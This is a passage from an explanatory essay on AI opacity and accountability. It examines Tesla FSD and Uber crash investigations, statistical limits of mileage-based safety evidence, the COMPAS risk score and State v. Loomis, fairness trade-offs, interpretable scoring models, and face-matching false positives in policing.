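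The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the software, as the probable cause. She spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, including 5 of the last 6 seconds before the crash. The agency also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, among other factors. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars might interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking switched on. The SUV avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

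### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

Radar detected Herzberg long before she showed up on camera. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, brakes and changes lanes using cameras alone, and the driver must supervise it. Tesla started to drop radar in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect when the cameras' view is too poor, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). With this document, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an engineering analysis of that software, numbered EA26002, on March 18, 2026.

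NHTSA's analysis of Tesla's FSD software covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA also plans to examine six more recent incidents.

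Tesla began updating its detection software on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla judged that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA closed the preliminary phase of its investigation, it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla also described limits in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

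NHTSA then asked for much more in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of July 2 with 24 numbered requests. For each crash, it wants the software version, the number and timing of alerts, video with and without annotations, and a drawing of the path FSD was planning to follow. Tesla evidently has some readable outputs to give, and these would let NHTSA reconstruct at least part of the last few seconds before each crash, as the NTSB did in Tempe.

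In other requests, NHTSA treats the detection software as a trained classifier. It asks how many images Tesla used to train and test two versions of the software, how many showed fog, glare or dust, and how often each version was right and wrong. It also asks what threshold the software uses. If a classifier scores poor visibility from 0 to 1 and warns the driver above 0.8, for instance, lowering the threshold to 0.5 will catch more fog but also produce more false alarms. NHTSA also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility and whether the car then missed more real hazards. Uber had added its one-second pause for a similar reason, to avoid false alarms.

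Cofone and Strandburg say a developer can make these kinds of disclosures about even the most complex model. It is harder for Tesla to meet NHTSA's request to describe the conditions of reduced visibility that the system cannot recognise. Tesla can list the conditions that the system failed to recognise in tests. But if the software learned from examples, it contains no rule that lists the rest, and Tesla would have to find them by further testing or by studying what the classifier responds to.

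Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. The engineering analysis could give NHTSA a basis to seek a recall, according to Transport Topics. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the investigation as current.

So far, the evidence points to sensors and design choices as causes of safety problems at least as much as to opacity. If glare blinds a camera, the network loses that camera's view, however well engineers understand the network. Tesla chose to rely on cameras, and in 2024 it changed the colour of the alert for degraded performance from red to yellow and removed the chime. People can question these choices without looking inside a network. In its letter, NHTSA quotes an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us" and demands everything related to it.

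Supervision is a problem with Teslas, as it was in Tempe. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* describes a congressman's letter citing 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. In October 2026 a Tesla hit a parked patrol car at a closed-off crash scene in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends notes that no one has independently confirmed this, but that the car's data logs could show what the system was doing.

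The public might not learn the answer. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much anyone can learn from the redacted federal records of such cases. This opacity comes from secrecy, and NHTSA could reduce it without any advance in interpretability.

### Braking because the brake light is on

Neither investigation has established that a network learned to drive by the wrong cue, but any network that learns by copying people is at risk of doing so. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses a brake light to explain a form of this danger that is specific to driving.

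A network might learn when to brake from recordings of a human driver in which the camera can see both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The driver brakes because a pedestrian is in the way, but the light is a much simpler cue. If 1,000 frames contain ten periods of braking, each 30 frames long, and the light lags one frame behind the pedal, the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong for the first frame of each period and the first frame after it ends. The rule is therefore right for 98% of the frames.

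Suppose a network learns from recorded drives to brake when the dashboard brake light is on, and this rule scores 98% on the recordings. When the network drives the car itself, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so the network never starts to brake, even if a pedestrian steps out. A second network, trained with the dashboard covered, has to learn from the road and may well drive better, even though it had less information.

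This is a shortcut like Pomerleau's grass, but here the misleading cue depends on the car's own behaviour. A human driver controls the light in the recordings, while the network controls it on the road. A larger set of recordings from the same driver would contain the same link between light and pedal, and so would a test set. De Haan and colleagues found the effect in experiments with video games and simulated robots. In the video games, they printed the player's previous move on the screen as a number. Networks trained on these screens played worse than those trained on the ordinary ones, because they had learned to repeat the previous move.

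A real car's cameras rarely record its own brake light, but its software may use the car's recent speed and past positions, which also reveal what the driver was just doing. An engineer who could see that the network depended on these inputs would know what to test.

De Haan and colleagues, though, found the right cues mainly by experiment. They trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, so they could switch each input on or off. They then ran it with different subsets and kept the one that performed best, or asked an expert what to do in situations where different subsets led to different actions. For images, they first had to compress each frame into a short list of factors, because hiding single pixels would not remove a brake light. Their method therefore needs both a partly readable description of the scene and testing.

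### Counting miles instead

One objection is that a regulator could ignore how a car works and count its crashes. If a fleet has driven far enough with few enough injuries, its record already includes the effects of every shortcut, bad rule and blinded camera. On this view, requiring an understanding of how the cars work could even cause deaths, by delaying cars that are safer than human drivers.

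How far is far enough? Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, worked it out for deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the rate r is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. If deaths occur independently at that rate, the chance of driving n miles without one is

e^(−rn).

To claim with 95% confidence that a fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, its deathless run must be so long that drivers at the human rate would have had at most a 5% chance of matching it. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 and solving for n gives

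n = −ln(0.05)/r = 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so this would take about twelve and a half years. If one death occurred, the fleet would need about 435 million miles. Showing that its death rate is 20% lower than the human rate would take about 5 billion miles, because a difference that small is hard to distinguish from chance.

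Injuries are more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. Kalra and Paddock used a figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, for which the formula gives just under 4 million miles.

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the taxis' crashes over 56.7 million miles in four cities with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. The second figure is based on very few crashes, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 39% to 99%. The researchers work for Waymo, but their paper appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, and outsiders can check some of the data because companies must report such crashes to NHTSA. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered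 25.3 million miles and found two bodily injury claims, where human drivers would have produced about 26.

By September 2025, Waymo had reported 127 million miles of driving. At RAND's rate for human drivers, that distance would produce 1.4 deaths on average, with about a one in four chance of none. Waymo's cars have been present at fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a line of stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo. These counts are too small to show whether Waymo prevents deaths, but the injury figures are impressive even after a generous allowance for the authors' interest in the result.

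Opaque networks don't necessarily make a car unsafe. Waymo's cars rely heavily on deep networks and seem to injure fewer people than human drivers do. But they also carry lidar and radar and stay within areas the company has prepared for, so their record is weak evidence about the safety of a car that relies on cameras and drives anywhere. The crash figures also don't show which part of the system accounts for any reduction in injuries.

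### What an update does to the record

A mileage total describes only the software that drove those miles and the roads it drove on. Critics of the record-based approach argue that companies change the software every few weeks and keep adding cities, so the evidence is always out of date.

Not every software change needs 275 million miles of driving to show that it is safe. FSD version 15, for example, makes the turn signals quieter. But the notes that Teslarati reprints also announce a new vision encoder, the part that processes camera images, and claim that it improved the rate of critical interventions by a factor of 25. If that is true, miles driven with the old version are a poor guide to the safety of the new one. And if retraining the encoder can improve driving that much, it could also introduce a fault.

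How quickly the record would reveal such a fault depends on how often the fault causes harm. Suppose an update adds one serious crash per million miles, and the fleet drives 2 million miles a week. The formula gives a 95% chance of at least one such crash within 3 million miles, or about ten days. The record would reveal this fault quickly, but only after someone was hurt. If the update instead added one death per 100 million miles, which would roughly double the human rate, the fleet would need 300 million miles to reach the same 95% chance of at least one such death. That would take nearly three years, and the company would have replaced the software many times by then.

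In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, many of them in Austin. The school district there reported more violations after the company had tried to fix the fault. Stopped school buses are a tiny part of what a robotaxi encounters, so a fleet can handle them badly and still have excellent injury figures as long as no child steps out.

Before releasing a new version of the driving software, companies can replay recorded scenes through it and test it in simulated ones. This carries over much of the evidence from earlier versions, but only for scenes that somebody has recorded or thought of. Uber's 50,000 runs along the same route show how much even a long record can miss. Companies also need to keep good records of each version's use. NHTSA had to ask Tesla which version of FSD each car was running when it crashed and how many miles Tesla's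 cars had driven in each mode, because nobody can calculate a crash rate for any version without those figures.

Understanding how a driving system works can help engineers narrow down what an update might have changed. In a car with separate stages, a company that alters only the planner can keep its test results for perception, although it must still test how the two work together. Retraining an end-to-end network may change all of its learned parameters at once, in which case engineers can't assume that any of its behaviour is unchanged. Some researchers try to give trained planners a similar advantage to separate stages by making decisions pass through named concepts, as in a system called CW-Net. Vehicle safety standards could require evidence of what an update changed. Until engineers can provide that evidence, a company that retrains its network has to rely on replayed scenes, simulation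 and the first few million miles on public roads.

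## Secrecy, bias and the right to contest a sentencing score

Injury counts can show that a fleet of cars is safe on average even if nobody understands its software, but a defendant at a sentencing hearing needs an answer about himself, which an average can't provide. According to the fourth premise, opacity hides unfair treatment and keeps people from challenging it. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, whose calculations a company keeps secret.

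### A formula without its weights

The name stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. A company called Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments decide how to place, supervise and treat offenders. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, describe how it works, as far as outsiders can tell. A questionnaire supplies 137 items. Some of them, such as the number of past arrests, come from the criminal file. Others come from an interview, including a question about how hard the person finds it to get a job that pays more than the minimum wage. The software combines groups of answers into subscales and puts these into a formula along with two ages. For the risk of violent reoffending, the formula is as follows, with the weights numbered to keep them apart:

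raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance.

The software then converts the raw score to a whole number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with other people's scores.

Northpointe publishes the formula but not the weights or how the answers add up to a subscale. Suppose police first arrested a man at 16, but his file gives the age as 14. If w₂, the weight on age at first arrest, were 0.02, the mistake would add 0.04 to his raw score; if it were 0.5, the mistake would add a whole point. Without the weight, he can't tell whether correcting the file would change his score much.

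Outsiders also can't check what Northpointe says about its own product. Rudin and colleagues examined people in Broward County, Florida, who had been arrested only once and, as far as the data showed, had nothing else that would raise their scores. For these people, age and age at first arrest are the same number, so under the published formula their raw scores should fall in a straight line as age rises. Instead, the general reoffending score fell by about 0.056 per year of age up to 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that. Rudin and colleagues had no data on the answers about work or drugs, so they call their reconstruction a conjecture, which only Northpointe could confirm.

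A long questionnaire also leaves more room for typing errors. Rudin calculates that if people mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all questionnaires will contain a mistake. With 137 independent entries, the figure is 1 − 0.99¹³⁷, or about 75%. I think this overstates the danger to any one score, because by Rudin and colleagues' count, the general reoffending score uses only 26 of the questionnaire items and the two ages, which lowers the figure to about 25%. That is still high for a score that can affect a person's liberty. Rudin and colleagues cite people who received wrong scores because of wrong criminal histories and had no way to correct them after the decision.

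### Loomis's appeal

Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS as its statewide risk assessment tool in 2012. Soon afterwards, prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge's presentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales: pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report also warned that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether to imprison someone. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years' confinement and five years' supervision.

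Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. He said that he couldn't check the accuracy of a secret calculation, that the score described a group and not him, and that COMPAS took his sex into account.

Loomis's argument about secrecy relied on *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which a judge imposed a death sentence partly because of information that the defence never saw. The lead opinion in the US Supreme Court held that this violated due process because the defendant had no opportunity to deny or explain the information. A Wisconsin court later applied the same reasoning to lesser sentences. Loomis said he was in a similar position because he could see three bars on a chart but couldn't answer them without knowing how Northpointe weighed the factors.

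The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected Eric Loomis's appeal in July 2016. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, wrote that Loomis and the judge had access to the same copy of his risk assessment. It listed 21 questions with their answers, such as how many times police had arrested him (12). He could have disputed any of these answers, or offered other evidence that the scores were wrong.

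This is a good reply to a complaint about false facts, but Loomis was also complaining about the reasoning. He could dispute whether he had 12 arrests, but he couldn't argue that COMPAS gave them too much weight, because neither he nor the judge knew the weight. Being equally uninformed didn't help either of them test the score.

Nobody in the courtroom could establish how COMPAS used sex. Loomis believed that it treated being male as a risk factor. The state believed that it assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. Bradley held that using sex makes the scores more accurate either way, and that Loomis hadn't proved that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with Bradley's result, wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The justices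 had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers. The court had also refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe.

The court did limit what judges may do with a score. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the determining factor in whether he can safely stay in the community. They must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any report that contains a COMPAS score must warn the judge in writing that:

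- Northpointe has relied on its ownership of COMPAS to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate number of minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet checked it on Wisconsin's population;
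- Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Bradley expected these warnings to help judges decide how much weight to give a score. They are accurate, but it is hard to see how a judge could act on them. If a black defendant's report shows a 9 with a warning that such scores may be too high, the judge still can't work out what the score should have been. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Loomis's judge had met that standard by saying he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. There isn't much reason to show judges a score if it is safest when it doesn't affect the sentence.

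By the time of the ruling, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment at sentencing, and other states permitted it. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) says that risk scores nevertheless play only a minor role in sentencing, because American law mostly punishes people for what they have done. Courts and agencies use them far more in decisions about bail, parole and social services.

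### The error rates in Broward County

Less than two months before the Loomis ruling, the nonprofit news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias. Northpointe had given ProPublica the basics of its formula shortly before publication, but not the specific calculations, so the reporters had to judge the tool by its results. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they used a public records request to obtain the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County from 2013 and 2014. They kept only the pretrial scores, because the county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The most famous evidence about sentencing scores therefore comes from pretrial scores.

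The reporters matched the scores to later court records by name and date of birth. They counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new offence within two years. They treated any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels "medium" or "high", as a prediction of reoffending. People with these scores are "flagged" in the table.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
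| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have received a low score.

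Northpointe replied that its scores meant the same thing for both groups, and the last row of the table supports this. About 60% of flagged defendants reoffended, whether they were black or white. ProPublica answered that this might satisfy the judges who use the scores, but that defendants would see it very differently, particularly those whom COMPAS wrongly classed as future criminals.

*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a mistake in how ProPublica's reporters assembled their two-year data. The mistake raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It also affects the last row of the table, but it barely changes the two rows of error rates, so the disparity that ProPublica reported remains.

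Another of ProPublica's claims has weaker support. ProPublica fitted a statistical model to the scores and concluded that black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score, after allowing for age, sex, past crimes and later reoffending. Rudin and colleagues object that the model didn't capture the nonlinear relationship between age and score. When they subtracted their own estimate of the effect of age, they found that COMPAS doesn't necessarily depend on race beyond race's links with age and criminal history, but they couldn't verify this either. If Northpointe had published the complete calculation, both sides could have checked whether it used race.

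### Why both sides could be right

Northpointe and ProPublica were measuring different things, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no tool could have satisfied both of them in Broward County. The proof takes four quantities, each of which describes one group of defendants:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend;
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags;
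- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom it fails to flag;
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

Out of everyone in the group, the tool correctly flags a fraction p × (1 − FNR) and wrongly flags a fraction (1 − p) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore

(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV,

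and dividing both sides by 1 − p gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose that in both groups, 60% of flagged defendants reoffend (a PPV of 0.6) and the tool misses 35% of reoffenders. With Broward's base rate of 0.51 for black defendants, the false positive rate is (0.51/0.49) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.65, or about 0.45. With the base rate of 0.39 for white defendants, it is (0.39/0.61) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.65, or about 0.28. The calculation does not use race as an input, and the 17-point gap comes entirely from the difference in base rates.

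A designer could insist on equal error rates instead, say a false positive rate and a false negative rate of 0.35 in each group. Then 66% of the flagged black defendants would reoffend, but only 54% of the flagged white defendants. The same score would imply a different likelihood of reoffending depending on the defendant's race, which Northpointe said a fair tool must avoid. The conflict disappears only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool makes no mistakes.

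The base rates are disputable because they measure arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 0.51 and 0.39 reflects policing. Neither the formula nor a model trained on the same records can detect this.

Interpretability doesn't remove the conflict either, so someone still has to decide which kind of unfairness to accept. The formula has no term for how a tool arrives at its flags, so it applies equally to a secret questionnaire, a deep network and a short written rule. Rudin and colleagues found that a model that used only the defendant's age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. A readable model makes it easier to see what it counts and where it draws the line, so that people can argue about whether a 19-year-old should be flagged because of their age.

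### Four lines in place of a questionnaire

Rudin's main argument against tools like COMPAS is that they are unnecessary. Rudin reports that, on the Broward data, the four-line CORELS list described earlier is about as accurate as COMPAS for both reoffenders and non-reoffenders. The list needs only a person's age, sex and number of prior offences.

A judge may want a probability instead of a yes or no, and Wang and colleagues, with Rudin among them, built models that provide one. The shortest comes from a program called RiskSLIM, which looks for small tables of whole-number points. For Broward County it gives one point to anyone aged 31 or under, one for four or more prior misdemeanour charges, and one for any charge in the last three years. The estimated chance of a new conviction-bearing charge within two years is

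1/(1 + e^(2 − points)),

which comes to 12% for no points, 27% for one, 50% for two and 73% for three. Take a man of 28 whose file shows one misdemeanour charge from two years ago. He has two points and a 50% risk. If his lawyer can show that the charge is really four years old, he drops to one point and 27%. Loomis had no way of making an argument like that.

To compare accuracy, Wang and colleagues used the AUC. This is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen reoffender than to a randomly chosen non-reoffender, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect. These are some of the results for general reoffending within two years, from 1,956 records in Broward County and about 250,000 in Kentucky:

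| Model | What a person can read | AUC, Broward | AUC, Kentucky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | Very little | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| Explainable boosting machine | A graph for each factor | 0.664 | 0.751 |
| RiskSLIM | A three-line table of points | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| COMPAS | The formula without its weights | 0.631 | – |
| Public Safety Assessment | A public table with seven factors | 0.605 | 0.711 |

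The explainable boosting machine adds up contributions from each factor and a few pairs of factors, and it scores within a point of the black box. This supports Rudin's claim that secrecy and complexity add almost no accuracy here. The claim is weaker for very short models. In Broward County, RiskSLIM scored slightly below COMPAS, but the difference is well within the noise for such a small sample. In Kentucky, where there is much less noise, it scored five points below the boosted trees. Its Kentucky table counts only prior arrests, so it ignores anything else that matters. There may be a small tradeoff between getting the best accuracy and having a model that fits on an index card.

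In her opinion in the Loomis case, Abrahamson cited similar evidence from a 2014 study, in which a model with only four factors (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did.

Wang and colleagues also found that models predict less well when their training records come from somewhere else. Boosted trees scored 0.659 on Broward records when trained on other Broward records, but only 0.617 when trained on Kentucky's. The three-line tables fell from 0.622 to 0.568. This lends some support to the Wisconsin court's warning about national samples, which applies equally to readable and secret models. But a county can retrain a public model on its own records, while it has to ask the vendor to adjust a secret one.

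A readable table of points also helps judges account for facts that aren't in the database. COMPAS doesn't take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge can see what a table of points leaves out and use its scale to adjust the total. Wang and colleagues suggest, for example, that a court could take off three points for drug treatment to offset four points for past drug arrests. Nobody can sensibly adjust a COMPAS score of 8 this way without knowing what went into it.

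### Should courts insist on a glass box?

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. She and the legal scholar Brandon Garrett have since argued for a right to a "glass box" in criminal cases, a model that people can fully understand. The government would have to justify using any other kind of model against a defendant.

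Much would depend on what "equally well" means. In Kentucky, most courts would probably accept an AUC of 0.751 as equivalent to 0.759, but they might not accept 0.708. A vendor would have an incentive to dispute even very small differences.

Companies might also stop developing such tools if they had to give them away. Rudin and colleagues accept that Northpointe invested years of research in COMPAS and that protecting such work is generally reasonable. They reply that academics will build equally accurate models for free. This seems convincing for predictions from criminal records, because such models already exist and their code is public. Rudin also suggests that governments could pay a lump sum for a model and then publish it.

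Another worry is that people will game a model once they know its rules. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should be hard to game except by actually improving. A score based on age and criminal record fits her argument, since a defendant can't make himself older or erase his priors. But he can give more favourable answers to interview questions about work and drugs, which is a reason to leave those questions out.

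The most radical critics would abolish risk scores altogether. Wang and colleagues cite the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and the Pretrial Justice Institute, which object that predictions from arrest records will deepen racial and economic disparities. Making the model interpretable doesn't resolve this objection, because a rule such as "more than three priors" has the same effect whether it is public or secret. Wang and colleagues respond that judges without scores look at the same records and rely on intuition, which studies have found to be less accurate than statistics.

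Kentucky's experience partly supports both sides. In 2013 the state adopted the Public Safety Assessment, a tool whose points anyone can look up. A later study found that the gap in pretrial release between white and black defendants then seemed to grow. Within any one county, both groups saw similar increases in release, but white defendants benefited more across the state as a whole because judges in different counties applied the scores differently. Readable tools are also vulnerable to bad data. Rudin and colleagues mention an error with a transparent scoring system that led to the release of a dangerous person, who then committed a murder while on bail.

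I still think the case for a transparent score is strong. Critics have shown that such a score can be unfair, inaccurate or badly used, but they haven't identified any way that secrecy helps defendants. If Loomis had seen the weights, he could have challenged them, though he might still have lost.

### Why the result doesn't carry over to images

Rudin limits her claim about accuracy to what she calls structured data with meaningful features, such as criminal records, so it does not show that a short rule list could replace a deep vision model. Each column in a table of criminal records already stands for something a person understands, such as age or the number of prior arrests. Police officers and clerks did the difficult work of turning events into those columns before any model used them.

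An image has no columns like "number of priors". A 32×32 colour thumbnail consists of 3,072 numbers, none of which means anything alone. A change from 2 priors to 4 means the defendant's history is different, but moving a pedestrian five pixels to the left may change hundreds of the image's numbers although the scene contains the same pedestrian. A rule such as "if pixel 1,000 is brighter than 0.5, predict pedestrian" is therefore useless, even though it is easy to read.

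Complex models probably also offer less benefit with criminal records than with images. Even the best models in Broward County had an AUC of only about 0.67, presumably because a person's age and past arrests contain limited information about what he will do next year. By contrast, a photograph of a pedestrian normally contains everything needed to recognise one, and deep networks are far better than simple models at finding it.

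Developers could train a network to turn pixels into named features and then apply readable rules to those features, as some interpretable image models do. Defendants could challenge the rules, but the step from pixels to features would still depend on a deep network. If face matching had picked out a defendant, a glass box with the single rule "if the similarity is above 0.9, report a match" would be of little use to him, because he needs to dispute the similarity itself.

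## Vision models that judge faces in criminal justice

A defendant who wants to dispute a similarity score from face matching software has to know what it measures. The software uses a deep vision model to turn the face in each photograph into a list of numbers, then calculates how close the two lists are.

### From a face to a list of candidates

A police search begins with a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, which is often a frame from a security camera. The American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in court for a Florida man named Robert Dillon, describes the next steps. The software finds the face, may resize or enhance it, and converts it into a list of numbers called a template. It compares this template with the stored template of every photograph in the database, called the gallery, and gives each pair a similarity score. Then it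 returns a list of candidates.

Templates are useful only if two photographs of the same person produce similar numbers despite changes in light, age and expression. FaceNet, a network that Google researchers published in 2015, learned this from sets of three photographs: a and p, which show the same person, and n, which shows somebody else. The loss for each set was

max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 0.2),

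where d is the squared distance between two templates. If a and p are 0.5 apart and a and n are 0.6 apart, the loss is 0.1, so gradient descent moves a and p closer together and n further away. The loss reaches zero once the stranger is at least 0.2 further off than the second photograph of the same person. A FaceNet template has 128 numbers. Nobody assigns any of them to the width of the nose or to another feature that a witness could describe.

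If templates had three numbers instead of 128, the probe's template might be (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the gallery might contain Adam at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and Brian at (0, 0.6, 0.8). A common way to score similarity is to multiply the numbers in the same positions and add the products. Adam scores 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96, and Brian scores 0 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.48. With a threshold of 0.9, the software reports Adam but not Brian.

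A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more correct ones, especially in poor-quality images. A police force can also skip the threshold and ask for the 20 best candidates. The software then returns 20 people even if the offender isn't in the gallery, and at least 19 of them are the wrong person.

Some systems print the score as a percentage, which can be misread as the chance that the two pictures show the same person. If the offender isn't in the gallery, that chance is zero for every candidate, even one with a score of 93%.

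### Ten innocent lookalikes

Suppose the threshold is so strict that the software wrongly matches two different people only once in a million comparisons. A search of a gallery of 10 million faces makes 10 million comparisons, so the expected number of false matches is

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10.

If the offender is in the gallery and the software finds him, he is one of about 11 candidates, so each candidate has about a 9% chance of being the offender before police look at other evidence. The chance that such a search produces no false matches is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

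Florida's face recognition system, FACES, had more than 38.5 million images by 2022, according to the ACLU. At a rate of one false match per million comparisons, one search of it would produce about 38 or 39 false matches, though some might be pictures of the same person. To reduce the expected number to 0.1 in a gallery of 10 million images, the software could make only one false match per 100 million comparisons.

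These false matches are also the people in the gallery who look most like the offender by the network's measure. A detective or witness who compares the pictures may well see the resemblance too.

### Accuracy and demographic differences

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face matching algorithms that developers submit. In its 2018 test, which used 26.6 million photographs, the best algorithm failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches, down from 4% in 2014. By 2025 the Japanese company NEC reported an error rate of 0.07% on a NIST test with 12 million people. But these results are for photographs such as mug shots, in which people face the camera in good light. A shop's camera often films faces from above and in shadow.

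In 2019 NIST published a study of 189 algorithms and found that the rate of false matches was often 10 to 100 times higher for some groups than for others. It was generally highest for people from Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from eastern Europe. The gap varied a lot between algorithms. Several from China didn't have the usual high rate of false matches for East Asian faces, and some of the most accurate search algorithms had gaps too small for NIST to detect. *AI Algorithms Lead to Series of False Arrests*, an opinion column in The Western Journal, therefore goes too far in calling the gap between black or Asian faces and white ones a structural feature of the technology. NIST still publishes false match rates by age, sex and region of birth, and large differences remain for many algorithms.

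A tenfold difference in the false match rate matters in a big gallery. If the gallery includes a million women from one group and the software mistakes one for another once in a million comparisons, a search for one of these women turns up one innocent lookalike on average. If the software makes that mistake once in 100,000 comparisons, the search turns up ten on average.

People often cite an older study here, *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested how accurately commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ classified 1,270 photographs of members of parliament as male or female. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. These are not error rates for face matching. The study's lasting contribution was to break down accuracy by skin type and sex together, which exposed failures that an overall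 average had hidden.

A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet requires police to use only algorithms that NIST has evaluated and that meet a minimum accuracy in every demographic group, but it leaves the minimum percentage blank. Even with a high minimum, police would still need a way to find out whether a particular match was wrong.

### Robert Dillon and the 93% match

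Late on November 2, 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave with him. The ACLU alleges the following about the investigation, but no court has yet decided whether it is true.

A police officer used his phone to photograph security footage on a computer screen. The suspect's face in these pictures is blurry, turned to one side and partly in shadow. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran such pictures through a face matching system and reported that Dillon, a crab fisherman who lives more than 300 miles away, was "a 93% match on facial features". The sergeant didn't pass on how many other candidates there were or how they scored.

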